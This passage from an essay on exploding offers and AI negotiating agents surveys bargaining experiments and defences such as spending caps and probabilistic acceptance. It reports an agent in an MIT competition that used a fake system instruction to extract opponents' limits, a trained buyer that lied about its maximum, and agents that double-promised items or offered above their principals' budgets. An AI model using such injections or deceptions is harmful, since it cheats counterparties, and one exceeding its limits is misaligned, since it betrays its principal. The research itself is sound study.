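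Even a tiny cost of returning can then end the practice. Suppose coming back costs a buyer $1 in time or fees. Buyers would come back only if they expected to gain at least $1 from the purchase, so the seller can charge up to $1 more than they expected without losing any returning buyers. Buyers who foresee this expect a higher price, but the seller can add to that as well. Armstrong and Zhou show that the only outcome consistent with everyone's expectations is that no one returns, as if the original offer had been exploding.

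All of this requires the seller to recognise a returning customer. A door-to-door salesperson can do this, but a supermarket can't. Online sellers may be able to with tracking software. A buyer's agent that can ask again under a new identity would see the price offered to new customers, though payment systems that tie an agent to a named user could prevent this.

### Retaliation and second thoughts

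An exploding offer can hurt the proposer even after it is accepted, which the simple theory leaves out. *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way* (Lau, Bart and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on hiring that show this. A proposer chose between an exploding offer and one that let the recipient first find out whether a better alternative would arrive. A recipient who accepted could then change the proposer's payoff, much as a new employee can work hard or do the minimum. Many proposers chose exploding offers and earned substantially less as a result, mainly because recipients accepted and then punished them. Encouraging proposers to think through the consequences made them use the tactic less.

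People also resist exploding offers earlier, by refusing them. Pan and Zhao cite a 2017 study by Brown and colleagues in which buyers rejected binding exploding offers more often than purely self-interested buyers would.

An AI agent that compares only the numbers and holds no grudges would remove part of this check. In the example, switching from an open offer to an exploding one at $150 raises the seller's average profit from $25 to $50. The extra profit would vanish if resentful buyers rejected half of the exploding offers, or if each buyer later cost the seller $25 through returned goods, bad reviews or lost business. Neither would happen with an agent that buys at $150 and moves on to its next task.

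How much this matters depends on what the seller needs from the buyer afterwards. Someone who buys a standard item once has few ways to retaliate, with or without an agent. In employment, an agent may accept the contract but the principal does the work, and the principal can still resent how the employer got it signed. That requires the principal to know. An agent that reports only "accepted at $80,000" conceals the pressure from the one party that might respond to it. (Lau and colleagues studied people acting for themselves, so this is an inference from their results.)

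A right to withdraw acts as a check on exploding offers that doesn't depend on resentment. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested such a right in a small job market with five firms and six applicants. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned the product of their quality ratings, so the best firm and the best applicant gained most from matching with each other. Firms learned about the applicants gradually, through signals in the first, fourth and seventh of nine periods. Each session repeated the market 20 times, and the results below come from the last five repetitions.

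When firms could make exploding offers and acceptances were binding, the first hire came after only one of the three signals in 71% of markets, and in every market someone had accepted before the last signal arrived. When the rules allowed only open offers, 77% of markets had no hire until all three signals had arrived. In a third version, firms could still make exploding offers, but applicants could back out of an acceptance for a one-point penalty. Most firms still made exploding offers, yet 60% of these markets had no lasting hire until the final signal.

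Early hiring wasted little of the total earnings. The markets achieved 93% of the maximum joint earnings with binding exploding offers, 96% with open offers and 98% with the right to withdraw, while random matching would have achieved 75%. (The 98% excludes a session in which one applicant never accepted an offer.) Early hiring had a much larger effect on who gained. Compared with open offers, binding exploding offers reduced the best firm's earnings by 16% and raised the second-worst firm's by 45%. The top applicants also lost, while one of middling quality gained. Exploding offers helped the firms that would have fared worst if applicants had compared firms, because those firms could hire strong applicants before better firms knew whom to pursue.

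Some real markets have a similar rule. Over 350 American universities subscribe to a resolution that gives graduate applicants until April 15 to answer offers and lets those pressed to answer sooner accept and later withdraw. By contrast, law students almost never go back on an exploding offer from a judge.

Withdrawal can be useful even when it carries a fee. If the buyer's agent can accept the $140 price and cancel for a $10 fee, it will cancel only when the rival's quote is worth more than $70. The offer is then worth $64.50, which recovers more than half of the $8 lost to the exploding offer.

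### Agents that lose track of time

A deadline can put pressure on an AI agent only if the agent notices it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job package with several terms, such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each negotiation had a time limit of four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time as though it were spoken at 150 words a minute.

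The main tests used the version of GPT-5.1 that powered ChatGPT at the time. When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, they closed 4% of 300 deals. When each message also showed how many seconds remained, they closed 32%. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents who could see the remaining time accepted them far more often. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a set time, the same model closed at least 98% of deals. The model could therefore negotiate under a limit, but it did not reliably adapt to one measured in seconds.

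Reminding the agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching, and instructing them to act with urgency, produced more deals than the countdown did, even without exact information about the time left. Repeating the original limit at every turn helped much less.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 closed 45% of deals without the countdown and 72% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none and one version of the small model Qwen3-8B closed about 31%, with or without the countdown. Only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 2% to 36% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. The study had no human participants for comparison, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

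Under time pressure, these agents mostly let good deals expire rather than accepting poor terms for their principals. A counterparty that relies on a last-second demand would do badly against such an agent, as would everyone else. The obvious remedy is to show the agent a clock, which makes it more responsive to genuine deadlines and possibly to last-second demands. Sehgal and colleagues report that the two sides' combined payoff barely changed, but this cannot show whether a tougher opponent would have used the clock to take a larger share.

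The success of the urgency reminder also suggests a weakness, because a counterparty could write the same words when no deadline was near. The reminder contained no information about the time and reached each agent as a short prefix to the other side's message. Agents received reminders only in talks with a real time limit, so the experiment did not test whether false ones would make them accept bad terms. A safer design would take the time from a clock the principal controls and treat anything the counterparty writes about urgency as a claim to check.

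### Countdown and scarcity messages in shops

Sellers already try to hurry shoppers with countdown timers and low-stock warnings. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, warns that such pressure can make agents reason less before they proceed. The experiments on AI shoppers show mixed results.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an agent would pay because of a sales message. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence "Only a few left in stock" was worth at most 2% of the price on any of the six models with usable results. For GPT-4o, an expert recommendation was worth about 20%. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the scarce product 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet chose it 19% of the time. The scarcity message could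 therefore sway a choice between equally priced products, in opposite directions for different models, but it rarely outweighed a price difference.

Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight common promotional devices on four models. According to a summary by the Global Retail Alliance, the devices included countdown timers and low-stock warnings, and each model shopped 1,000 times for each product. Only star ratings consistently influenced the agents the way they influence human buyers. Scarcity messages had inconsistent or negative effects.

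Other work found agents easier to sway. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), one message told agents that a product was available only for the next hour. According to the MIT Media Lab's account of the experiments, persuasive messages, including those about scarcity, consistently shifted choices between otherwise identical products, and people were far less sensitive. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, also found models much more responsive than people, but to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information rather than time pressure.

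The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A message that wins nearly every tie appears to have a strong effect when the products are identical and almost none when their prices differ by 3%. Wording also matters, and Buecheler and colleagues tested only one sentence about scarcity, which mentioned no time limit.

None of these results shows that AI agents can resist exploding offers. An exploding offer pressures a buyer to buy now instead of looking further, but in the test by Buecheler and colleagues, the agent had to choose one of two products immediately and could not look for a third. A warning that stock was running out therefore gave it no reason to change its choice, except perhaps as a sign of popularity. Testing resistance to exploding offers would require letting agents collect more quotes and counting how often a countdown made them stop.

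### Deadlines from the agent's own principal

Time pressure can also come from the principal. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 AI agents. They told 20 of the agents to each complete at least three sales within five simulated days and at least two purchases within three. They also gave these agents a payment deadline and a limit on the price of each purchase. The agents still had their ordinary instructions to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully.

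Across five models, agents committed to 1,457 deals under ordinary instructions and 1,921 under the quota. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, with an increase for every model. Deals grew by about a third and double promises by about half, so busier trading alone probably does not explain the increase in double promises. Only 12% of agents told about the two targets met both, compared with 7% of agents not told.

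The quota changed behaviour more reliably than the shop messages did, probably largely because it came from the party the agent serves. A countdown badge is a seller's claim about a product, which an agent may ignore or even hold against the seller. The quota was also a direct instruction to close deals, whereas the agents in the job negotiations had to work out for themselves how much time had passed and what that implied for the next offer.

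Wang and colleagues imposed the targets and deadlines together, so we cannot tell from their results which had the larger effect. They also looked for broken rules, not poor prices. But a principal who writes "buy two by Friday" in effect adds a bonus to every purchase. Writing "buy by Friday if the price is below what we would pay elsewhere" sets the same deadline without adding that bonus.

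## How language-model agents fare against opponents who do not move

A principal who tells an agent to buy two items by Friday makes it favour agreement for that task. Language models may also favour agreement without such an instruction, and a hardliner could exploit this. An experiment testing for this has to distinguish three bad outcomes, because a single average score can conceal which one occurred. The hardliner may take most of the surplus in a deal that still leaves the principal slightly better off, it may push the agent past the principal's reservation price, or the two sides may deadlock and both lose the surplus.

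### Where a preference for agreement could come from

Instructions are the cause with the strongest evidence, because experimenters can change them while keeping the model the same. The sales quota in BazaarBench raised the number of deals by about a third. When Deng and colleagues described their agent as busy, the discount factor implied by its behaviour fell by about half.

The scoring used in training is another cause with direct evidence. Bergemann and colleagues found that it produced a deal-closing bias in one small model, but this doesn't establish that commercial models picked up a preference for agreement in the same way.

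The effect of training on human approval is harder to establish. Developers have people compare a model's answers and then strengthen the kinds they prefer, which might teach the model to accommodate whoever it is talking to. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that models acting as buyers "often prioritize reaching an agreement over maximizing economic surplus", and they partly attribute this to such training. However, they did not compare any model before and after it. Their prompt also told every buyer to reach a deal, so the models may just have been following instructions.

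One of the researchers' own tests casts doubt on the idea that approval training made models too sympathetic. If it had, a seller who begged for a higher price should have got much more out of them. But GPT-5.4's share of the surplus fell only from 44% against an ordinary seller to 42% against a begging one, and Kimi K2 Thinking's fell from 37% to 34%.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared models with people under matched conditions. The models favoured concessions and rejected few trades, while people took more risks. Both groups ended up with similar gains. Conceding readily therefore does not always reduce an agent's gains, though it may when the other side sets out to exploit it.

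### Training a buyer to keep the surplus

In Liu and colleagues' April 2026 experiment, a language model had up to six messages to buy a product from another model. The products came from Amazon listings. Both sides saw the list price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller knew its cost. A program blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer could not profit from a seller's arithmetic mistakes.

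The researchers took Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters, trained it as a buyer on 802 products and tested it on 128 others. For a budget v, a cost c and a price p, a completed deal scored

R = (v − p) / |v − c|

In the $100 sale, this score is the buyer's share of the surplus, so a price of $170 scores 0.3. The absolute value matters when no deal would suit both sides. If the seller's cost were $220, buying at that price would score (200 − 220) / 20, or −1. Ending without a deal scored 0, and offering more than the budget ended the talks with a score of −1. Overpaying was therefore worse than leaving, unlike in the training that Bergemann and colleagues used.

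The model first learned that lower opening offers led to cheaper purchases, and it lowered them so far that many sellers refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers a little and began closing deals again. Later it lowered them once more, but by then it had learned to keep sellers talking, and it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

Against an ordinary seller, the trained Qwen3-30B buyer reached a deal in 92% of negotiations and kept 84% of the surplus in those deals. If the seller would accept as little as $100 and the buyer would pay up to $200, that share is equivalent to a price of $116. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort reached deals just as often but kept 44% of the surplus, equivalent to $156. Before training, Qwen3-30B reached a deal in 73% of negotiations and kept 24% of the surplus, equivalent to $176. It also offered more than its budget in 10% of its negotiations.

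In one transcript, an untrained buyer agent negotiated for a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer wrote in its private notes that this was within its budget, although it was $4 over. It then offered $56 and told the seller that this was its maximum. Some of what looks like eagerness to agree may be bad bargaining.

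The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher", though it could have paid another $26. Training had taught it to imitate a buyer at its limit. The seller accepted the claim, noting privately that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and took the deal, keeping $6.76 of the $32.76 surplus. On average, a buyer that opened very low and pressed hard took about five-sixths of the surplus from an ordinary model and lost few deals. This is the clearest evidence so far that a hard line can be profitable against an AI agent.

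The trained buyer also did well against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4. It closed 75% of deals and kept 41% of the surplus, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% and kept 18%. When GPT-5.4 played both sides, the seller thus took about four-fifths of the surplus without being told to be tough. The list price may have helped the seller, since both sides could see it and, at least in the cologne example, it was well above what the buyer could pay.

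### A seller told not to budge

Liu and colleagues then told the seller to be stubborn, refuse almost every offer and hold out until it got the maximum for itself.

| Buyer | Closed a deal: ordinary seller | Closed a deal: unyielding seller | Offered over budget: ordinary seller | Offered over budget: unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92% | 40% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
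| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% | 8% | 0.2% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73% | 1% | 10% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 0.2% | 16% | 52% |

Most of these talks ended in deadlock. GPT-5.4 never offered more than its budget and almost never reached a deal, so neither side got the surplus.

The two weakest buyers in the table came closer to the behavior feared from agreement-seeking agents. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, offered more than its principal's limit in about half of its talks with the unyielding seller. The experiment stopped the talks at that point, but a real seller could have accepted. Some of these offers may have been mistakes rather than attempts to secure a deal at any price, since longer talks give an error-prone model more chances to slip. Either way, the seller's refusal to move led to offers that would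 have left the principal worse off than no deal.

In the paper's main comparison, the trained buyer kept 13% of the surplus against the unyielding seller, while GPT-5.4 kept 1.6% according to the main table and 3.4% according to the appendix. Liu and colleagues describe these as shares within completed deals, but that can't be right for the trained buyer. It closed 40% of deals, and keeping 13% of the surplus in each would give an average score of only about 0.05, but its reported average was 0.117. The numbers fit much better if failed talks count as zero. In that case, the trained buyer kept about a third of the surplus when it reached a deal, and GPT-5.4 kept between a quarter and a half, though in very few deals. The trained buyer's advantage would then come mostly from closing six times as many deals, rather than from better prices.

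It is also unclear how much any buyer could have won. The unyielding seller was a model acting stubborn, with no fixed minimum above its cost, and the paper does not report the lowest price it would have taken in each negotiation. If it had insisted on the $70 list price for the cologne, a buyer with $56 would have been right to refuse, and no amount of training could have got it a deal. The trained buyer's results show that at least 13% of the surplus was available on average, but not how far GPT-5.4 fell short of the best possible result.

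The seller's earnings also matter, because they determine whether anyone would choose to be this stubborn. The next table uses reported averages to roughly convert the results to the $100 sale, counting failed talks as zero and using the appendix's figure for GPT-5.4.

| | Ordinary seller | Unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as buyer | Buyer $40, seller $52 | Buyer $3, seller $3 |
| Trained Qwen3-30B as buyer | Buyer $77, seller $15 | Buyer $13, seller $27 |

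Against GPT-5.4, a seller who refused to make concessions earned about $3, down from $52. Against the trained buyer, the same refusal raised the seller's earnings from $15 to $27, because that buyer still reached a deal 40% of the time, so a buyer that can close deals with stubborn sellers gives them a reason to hold firm.

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues study such choices more systematically. They treat each language-model agent as a strategy its owner could choose, estimate from actual games how well each does against the others, and look for combinations in which no owner would gain by switching to another agent. The agents, including one that was rigid and selfish, divided a set of items that each side valued differently.

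Applying this method to the small table above shows that the buyer's principal does better with the trained model whichever seller it meets, and that the seller then does better by refusing to budge. With these choices, the two sides together earn $40 of the possible $100, compared with $92 when GPT-5.4 meets an ordinary seller. The example gives each side only two options, so it shows a danger that could arise but does not predict what real markets would do.

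The seller also lost deals by insulting the buyer. GPT-5.4 closed 64% of deals with an aggressive, insulting seller and 92% with the ordinary one. Its share of the surplus also fell, to 14% according to the main table or 24% according to the appendix.

### Hardball opponents that still make concessions

TERMS-Bench uses a program as the opponent because a stubborn language model behaves unpredictably, which makes it hard to say what a buyer should have done. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) wrote explicit rules for when the opponent accepts, how fast it concedes and when it leaves, and a language model only put the program's decisions into words. They reported results for 13 models, each of which played 1,800 negotiations as buyer or seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price would suit both sides.

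Where a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the time, but their shares of the surplus varied much more. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of possible deals and averaged 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and averaged 69%. As a buyer in the $100 sale, Doubao would pay about $148 and Claude about $130. The remaining model, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed 52% of possible deals and averaged 19% of the surplus. A simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room at each offer did twice as well as GPT-4o-mini.

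One of the six kinds of opponent played hardball. It usually took an aggressive stance, sent messages meant to pressure the agent, and conceded less if the agent had been conceding quickly. The paper breaks down results by opponent for ten models, and in ordinary negotiations where a deal was possible, nine of them got their smallest share from this opponent, between 8 and 11 percentage points below their average against the other five. GPT-5.4 got 46%, and GLM-5.1, the best of the ten in this test, got 59%.

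Those losses are modest, but the opponent was a mild hardliner. It gradually moved towards its own limit and could accept any offer within it. It walked away only in the later rounds, and only when the agent's latest offer would have left it worse off than no deal. An agent could therefore wait for a better price without risking a sale that the opponent still wanted. Refusing to move at all was a poor response, because an aggressive opponent became less willing to accept offers from an agent that barely moved. The test measures how agents cope with pressure and slow concessions, but not what they would do if the other side had committed itself to $180.

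The talks with no mutually acceptable price provide better evidence about a simple urge to agree. An agent that valued any deal at an extra $30 would sometimes buy when it should not. In 600 such talks each, 12 of the models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. This is strong evidence against the idea that recent models will accept any terms to reach agreement, but they might still pay more within the principal's limit to get a deal. The agents had also been told that their limit was absolute.

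A few models sometimes made offers beyond their own limits in the hopeless talks. Qwen3.6-Plus did so in about 6% of them, Grok 4.20 in about 4.5% and GLM-5.1 in 4%. Almost none of these offers led to a deal, but only because the other side needed even more. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models made no such offers.

Most agents also left it to the opponent to end the talks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke off fewer than 3% of their 1,800 negotiations, although a third were hopeless. In most of the others, the program eventually walked away. The agents faced no penalty for staying and had no other seller to visit, so these results don't show whether they were patient or reluctant to leave. A test with a better offer available elsewhere would distinguish the two.

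Zhang and colleagues also isolated the effect of words by building pairs of opponents that followed the same price rules but sent different messages. Only one opponent in each pair gave honest clues to its stance. All 13 models earned less with the honest clues, by about one to seven percentage points, even though the clues should have helped. The researchers think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle. Models seem to give too much weight to what an opponent says compared with how its price moves, a weakness that a bluffing hardliner could exploit.

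### When ruthless agents lose deals

The strongest evidence that a hard line can backfire comes from an MIT competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent bargained with every other, in over 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), an agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, lost many deals because other agents walked away, and it ended up claiming little for itself.

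*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study covering about 120,000 negotiations, separates the chance of a deal from its terms. Another model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents closed more deals but claimed less in each one, while dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents earned more overall because the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. The paper does not report the same overall advantage for haggling over a single price, which is closer to the sale discussed here.

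An agent can also be both warm and tough. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. MIT Sloan reports that it did well at both closing deals and claiming value. Participants wrote their own instructions, so other differences between the agents could explain part of these patterns.

The choice of model may matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, and their instructions reminded agents that they could walk away. In TERMS-Bench, the same model was unusually quick to leave, breaking off 65% of its negotiations although a deal was impossible in only a third. A ruthless agent would lose many deals against opponents like that. It might lose fewer against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which closed 99% of possible deals in the same tests. But GPT-5.4 also closed 99% of them and still reached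 deadlock with nearly every unyielding seller in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

"Inject+Voss", the agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition, first found out what the other side would accept. It sent what looked like a system instruction, asking its opponent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising to keep the answer private. Whenever the opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" A hardliner normally risks demanding too much because it doesn't know the other side's limit, and this trick removed most of that risk. Many opposing agents gave up the money, although as a group they later rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

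Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, found a similar trade-off among several parties negotiating over a building project. When the researchers gave the leading party an incentive to be greedy, it compromised less and proposed deals better for itself, but the group reached agreement significantly less often. One reason was that those proposals could reduce the score of another party whose consent the project needed. In a different session, though, all the parties settled on the deal that gave a greedy agent its highest score. These results come from early models.

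Models can also refuse to move. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. In the real-time job negotiations described earlier, by contrast, GPT-5.1 mostly let the time run out.

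We can infer little about price negotiation from Payne's results, because a simulated head of state has a very different role from a shopping assistant, and backing down in a nuclear crisis may do more harm than overpaying for a product. But the results make it hard to argue that current models are generally disposed to give in, since the role and the instructions seem to matter a great deal.

*LLM Rationalis?* found rigidity in ordinary bargaining as well. It compared four language models with human negotiators, including in situations where one side had more power. People adjusted to the situation, whereas the models tended to start at an extreme of the range of possible agreements and aim for a fixed point whatever their leverage. Such an agent may concede too much when it is strong and hold out for too much when it is weak, yet its average results across both cases could look reasonable.

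### What stronger models change

These results are all for models released before autumn 2026, and newer models do not always bargain better. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 averaged 61% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 averaged 53%, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Opus 4.6.

The side with the more capable agent generally does better. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games between over 30 models. As the models became more capable, the total gains rose, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. Differences in ability mattered less in negotiating a treaty than in dividing items or a shared budget. An agent that lost ground to a hardliner in these experiments may have done so partly because the hardliner was a better negotiator. Qwen3-30B is a special case because it beat much larger models after training on this one task.

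Understanding an opponent better does not automatically lead an agent to make better offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but their results did not reliably improve.

Zhang and colleagues compared agents with the best strategy that a computer could calculate against the same opponents. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden characteristics, including its limit and its stance, closed only 1% of the gap between the agent and that strategy. Telling it the true characteristics closed the gap completely. GPT-4o-mini did badly even when it knew the truth. Opus 4.7 could evidently use facts but made little use of accurate probabilities, which are usually all an agent has when deciding whether a seller's demand for $180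 is final.

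## Ways to refuse bad offers and still make deals

If an agent uses probabilities poorly during a negotiation, its principal can choose a policy beforehand and have the agent follow it. Unlike a single good decision, a policy can also deter bad offers, because sellers who know how the agent responds to a demand for $180 may not make it. But every policy has drawbacks, and each fails against some kind of opponent.

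### Acting before the threat arrives

According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act it would deter before the threat is made. A party that cannot act in time can commit itself to acting. For example, before the seller names a price, the buyer's agent could bind itself to pay no more than $150.

A party can also avoid threats by being impossible to reach. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom from relatives he cannot contact, so Schelling suggested a perhaps impractical law that would immediately confine a victim's friends and relatives. An AI agent can easily make itself unreachable by publishing an order with a top price of $150 and reading only the price in each reply. This keeps out threats, pleas and countdowns, but also honest information. A seller with a genuine bid of $170 from someone else could not prove it, and the principal would miss a deal that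 would have left it almost $30 better off.

A third defence is to hand the decision to someone or something that cannot concede. Schelling mentioned trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade after recording it. The equivalent for an AI agent is a payment program that blocks any price above $150, whatever the agent asks. A narrow mandate works similarly. If a country's delegates may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, another country cannot pressure them by threatening a tariff on something else. An agent with authority over price alone could ignore a seller who threatened to delay repairs on an earlier purchase. But it would also have to turn down useful trades, such as a lower price for later delivery.

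These defences must be in place and visible to the seller before the seller commits. Once a committed threat is on its way, Schelling wrote, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". If the seller's instructions fix the price at $180, an agent that holds firm loses its principal the $20 it would have gained by accepting.

Some sellers could lower their price but have staked their reputation on not doing so. Schelling observed that such a bargainer needs an excuse to concede, and that the other side can help supply one. If a seller has said publicly that it never goes below $180, the agent might offer $180 for the item plus accessories that cost the seller $30 and are worth $30 to the principal. Both sides then gain as much as they would if the item alone sold for $150, and the seller has kept its word. The agent should not boast afterward that the seller gave way, since that would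 take away the excuse.

### A limit the agent cannot exceed

A simpler defence is to cap what the agent can pay at the principal's reservation price, $200 in the example. This prevents an agreement-seeking agent from paying $230.

Models differ in how well they keep to such limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property, with buyers' budgets ranging from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget in 0.4% of cases, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 12%. All nine models are now old, but when Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, it still offered more than its budget in 0.8% of ordinary negotiations. In their own training runs, a penalty for exceeding the budget nearly eliminated the problem within a few rounds. A check outside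 the model, such as the payment program above, is safer still.

A limit doesn't stop an agent from accepting bad offers that fall within it. Zhang and colleagues instructed the buyers in *TERMS-Bench* to accept an offer within their reservation price if further gains were unlikely. A $195 demand from a seller who seems immovable meets both conditions, so a buyer following this instruction would accept it.

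A generous spending limit may also weaken an agent's bargaining. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount from the retail price was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. The budgets themselves may explain part of this gap, since a buyer with a budget below the retail price can buy only at a discount. Some agents also revealed their budgets despite instructions not to. Sellers then based their offers on those figures, and these agents paid more than the public retail price.

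Bergemann and colleagues found less of this weakness in stronger models. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept between 44% and 50% of the surplus, whether its price limit was low or high. But even a buyer that always keeps the same share pays more when its limit is higher. If it keeps 47% of the surplus from a seller with a cost of $100, it pays $153 with a limit of $200 and $132 with a limit of $160. A principal who values the item at $200 could therefore gain by giving the agent a limit of $160, but would lose every deal that required a price between $160 and $200.

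How low to set the limit depends partly on how many sellers the agent can approach. *Parallelism or Concession* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) analyses a buyer who needs one item and has time for only one round of negotiations. The buyer's agents give m sellers the same price cap at the same time. If each seller accepts with probability a, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − a)^m. A higher cap raises a but makes the purchase more expensive. Xu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions on sellers' prices, approaching more sellers never requires a higher cap and generally allows a lower one.

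To apply their model to the running example, suppose each seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $200. The buyer pays the cap if anyone accepts, and approaching a seller costs nothing. The buyer's average gain in dollars is 100(1 − a)[1 − (1 − a)^m], and the best caps are as follows.

| Sellers approached | Best cap | Chance of a purchase | Buyer's average gain | Extra agreements to cancel, on average |
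|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | 50% | $25 | 0 |
| 2 | $142 | 67% | $38 | 0.2 |
| 5 | $130 | 83% | $58 | 0.7 |
| 10 | $121 | 91% | $72 | 1.2 |

A buyer with ten sellers to approach can turn down a demand for $180 and will probably still get the item for $121. The example leaves out the drawback shown in the last column, which is that several sellers may accept at once. Backing out can then harm them and damage the buyer's reputation. Xu and Zhu's full model subtracts a cost for each extra agreement and for each conversation.

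They tested the approach in simulations and calculations for 1,944 market configurations, but not in live conversations between agents. The basic model also treats sellers' minimum prices as independent. If every seller used the same AI agent with the same hard line, approaching ten of them might help little more than approaching one.

### Refusing some of the time

With only one seller, a cap of $150 gives imitators no reason to demand more, but it loses every deal with a true hardliner who insists on $180. A cap of $200 saves those deals but lets imitators demand $180 too. The agent can instead accept a hard demand with a set probability.

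An agent can accept an unfair demand most of the time and still make it less profitable for the seller than a fair one. Suppose an even split of a $100 surplus is fair, but the seller demands $80. If the agent accepts with a probability of 0.625, the seller expects 0.625 × $80, or $50, the same as from an even split. If the agent accepts with a probability of 0.62, the seller expects only $49.60 and does better to ask for $50.

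For the general rule, let F be the seller's fair share, D its demand, and w what it would gain elsewhere after a refusal. If the agent accepts with probability p, the demand is unprofitable when

pD + (1 − p)w < F

p < (F − w) / (D − w)

When the seller has no alternative, p must be below F/D, which is about 83% for a demand of $60 and 56% for a demand of $90. An alternative makes refusal hurt the seller less, so the agent must refuse more often. If the seller could gain $20 elsewhere, the agent can accept the $80 demand up to 50% of the time, and this limit falls to 25% if the seller could gain $40 elsewhere. A seller with an alternative worth $50 or more loses nothing by risking a refusal, so no acceptance probability above zero will deter it.

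Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, describes this policy and credits the idea to *planecrash*, a work of online fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory. In the story, children learn to divide 12 sweets. If another child proposes to keep seven instead of six, a child should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. For a proposal to keep eight, the probability should be a little further below 6/8, so that the greedier proposal earns the proposer even fewer sweets on average.

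Samin applies the same reasoning to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 5, and the fair outcome is worth 2 to each. Under the general rule, a driver can swerve up to 102/105 of the time, or about 97%, and still leave the other with no reason to keep going. Even a small chance of refusal is enough when the refusal would hurt the threatener badly.

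### Hardliners and imitators in one population

The policy deters only sellers who can respond to it. Let q be the share of true hardliners, who demand $80 of the surplus whatever the agent does. The rest are imitators, who demand $80 only if it pays and otherwise settle for $50.

If the agent always accepts, every seller demands $80 and the principal gets $20. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 0.625, the imitators settle for an even split, which gives the principal $50. True hardliners still demand $80, and the principal gets 0.625 × 20, or $12.50, from each on average. The overall result is

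50(1 − q) + 12.5q = 50 − 37.5q

This is more than $20 as long as q is below 0.8.

| Share of true hardliners | Always accept | Accept just under 62.5% of the time | Never accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $50 | $50 |
| 20% | $20 | $42.50 | $40 |
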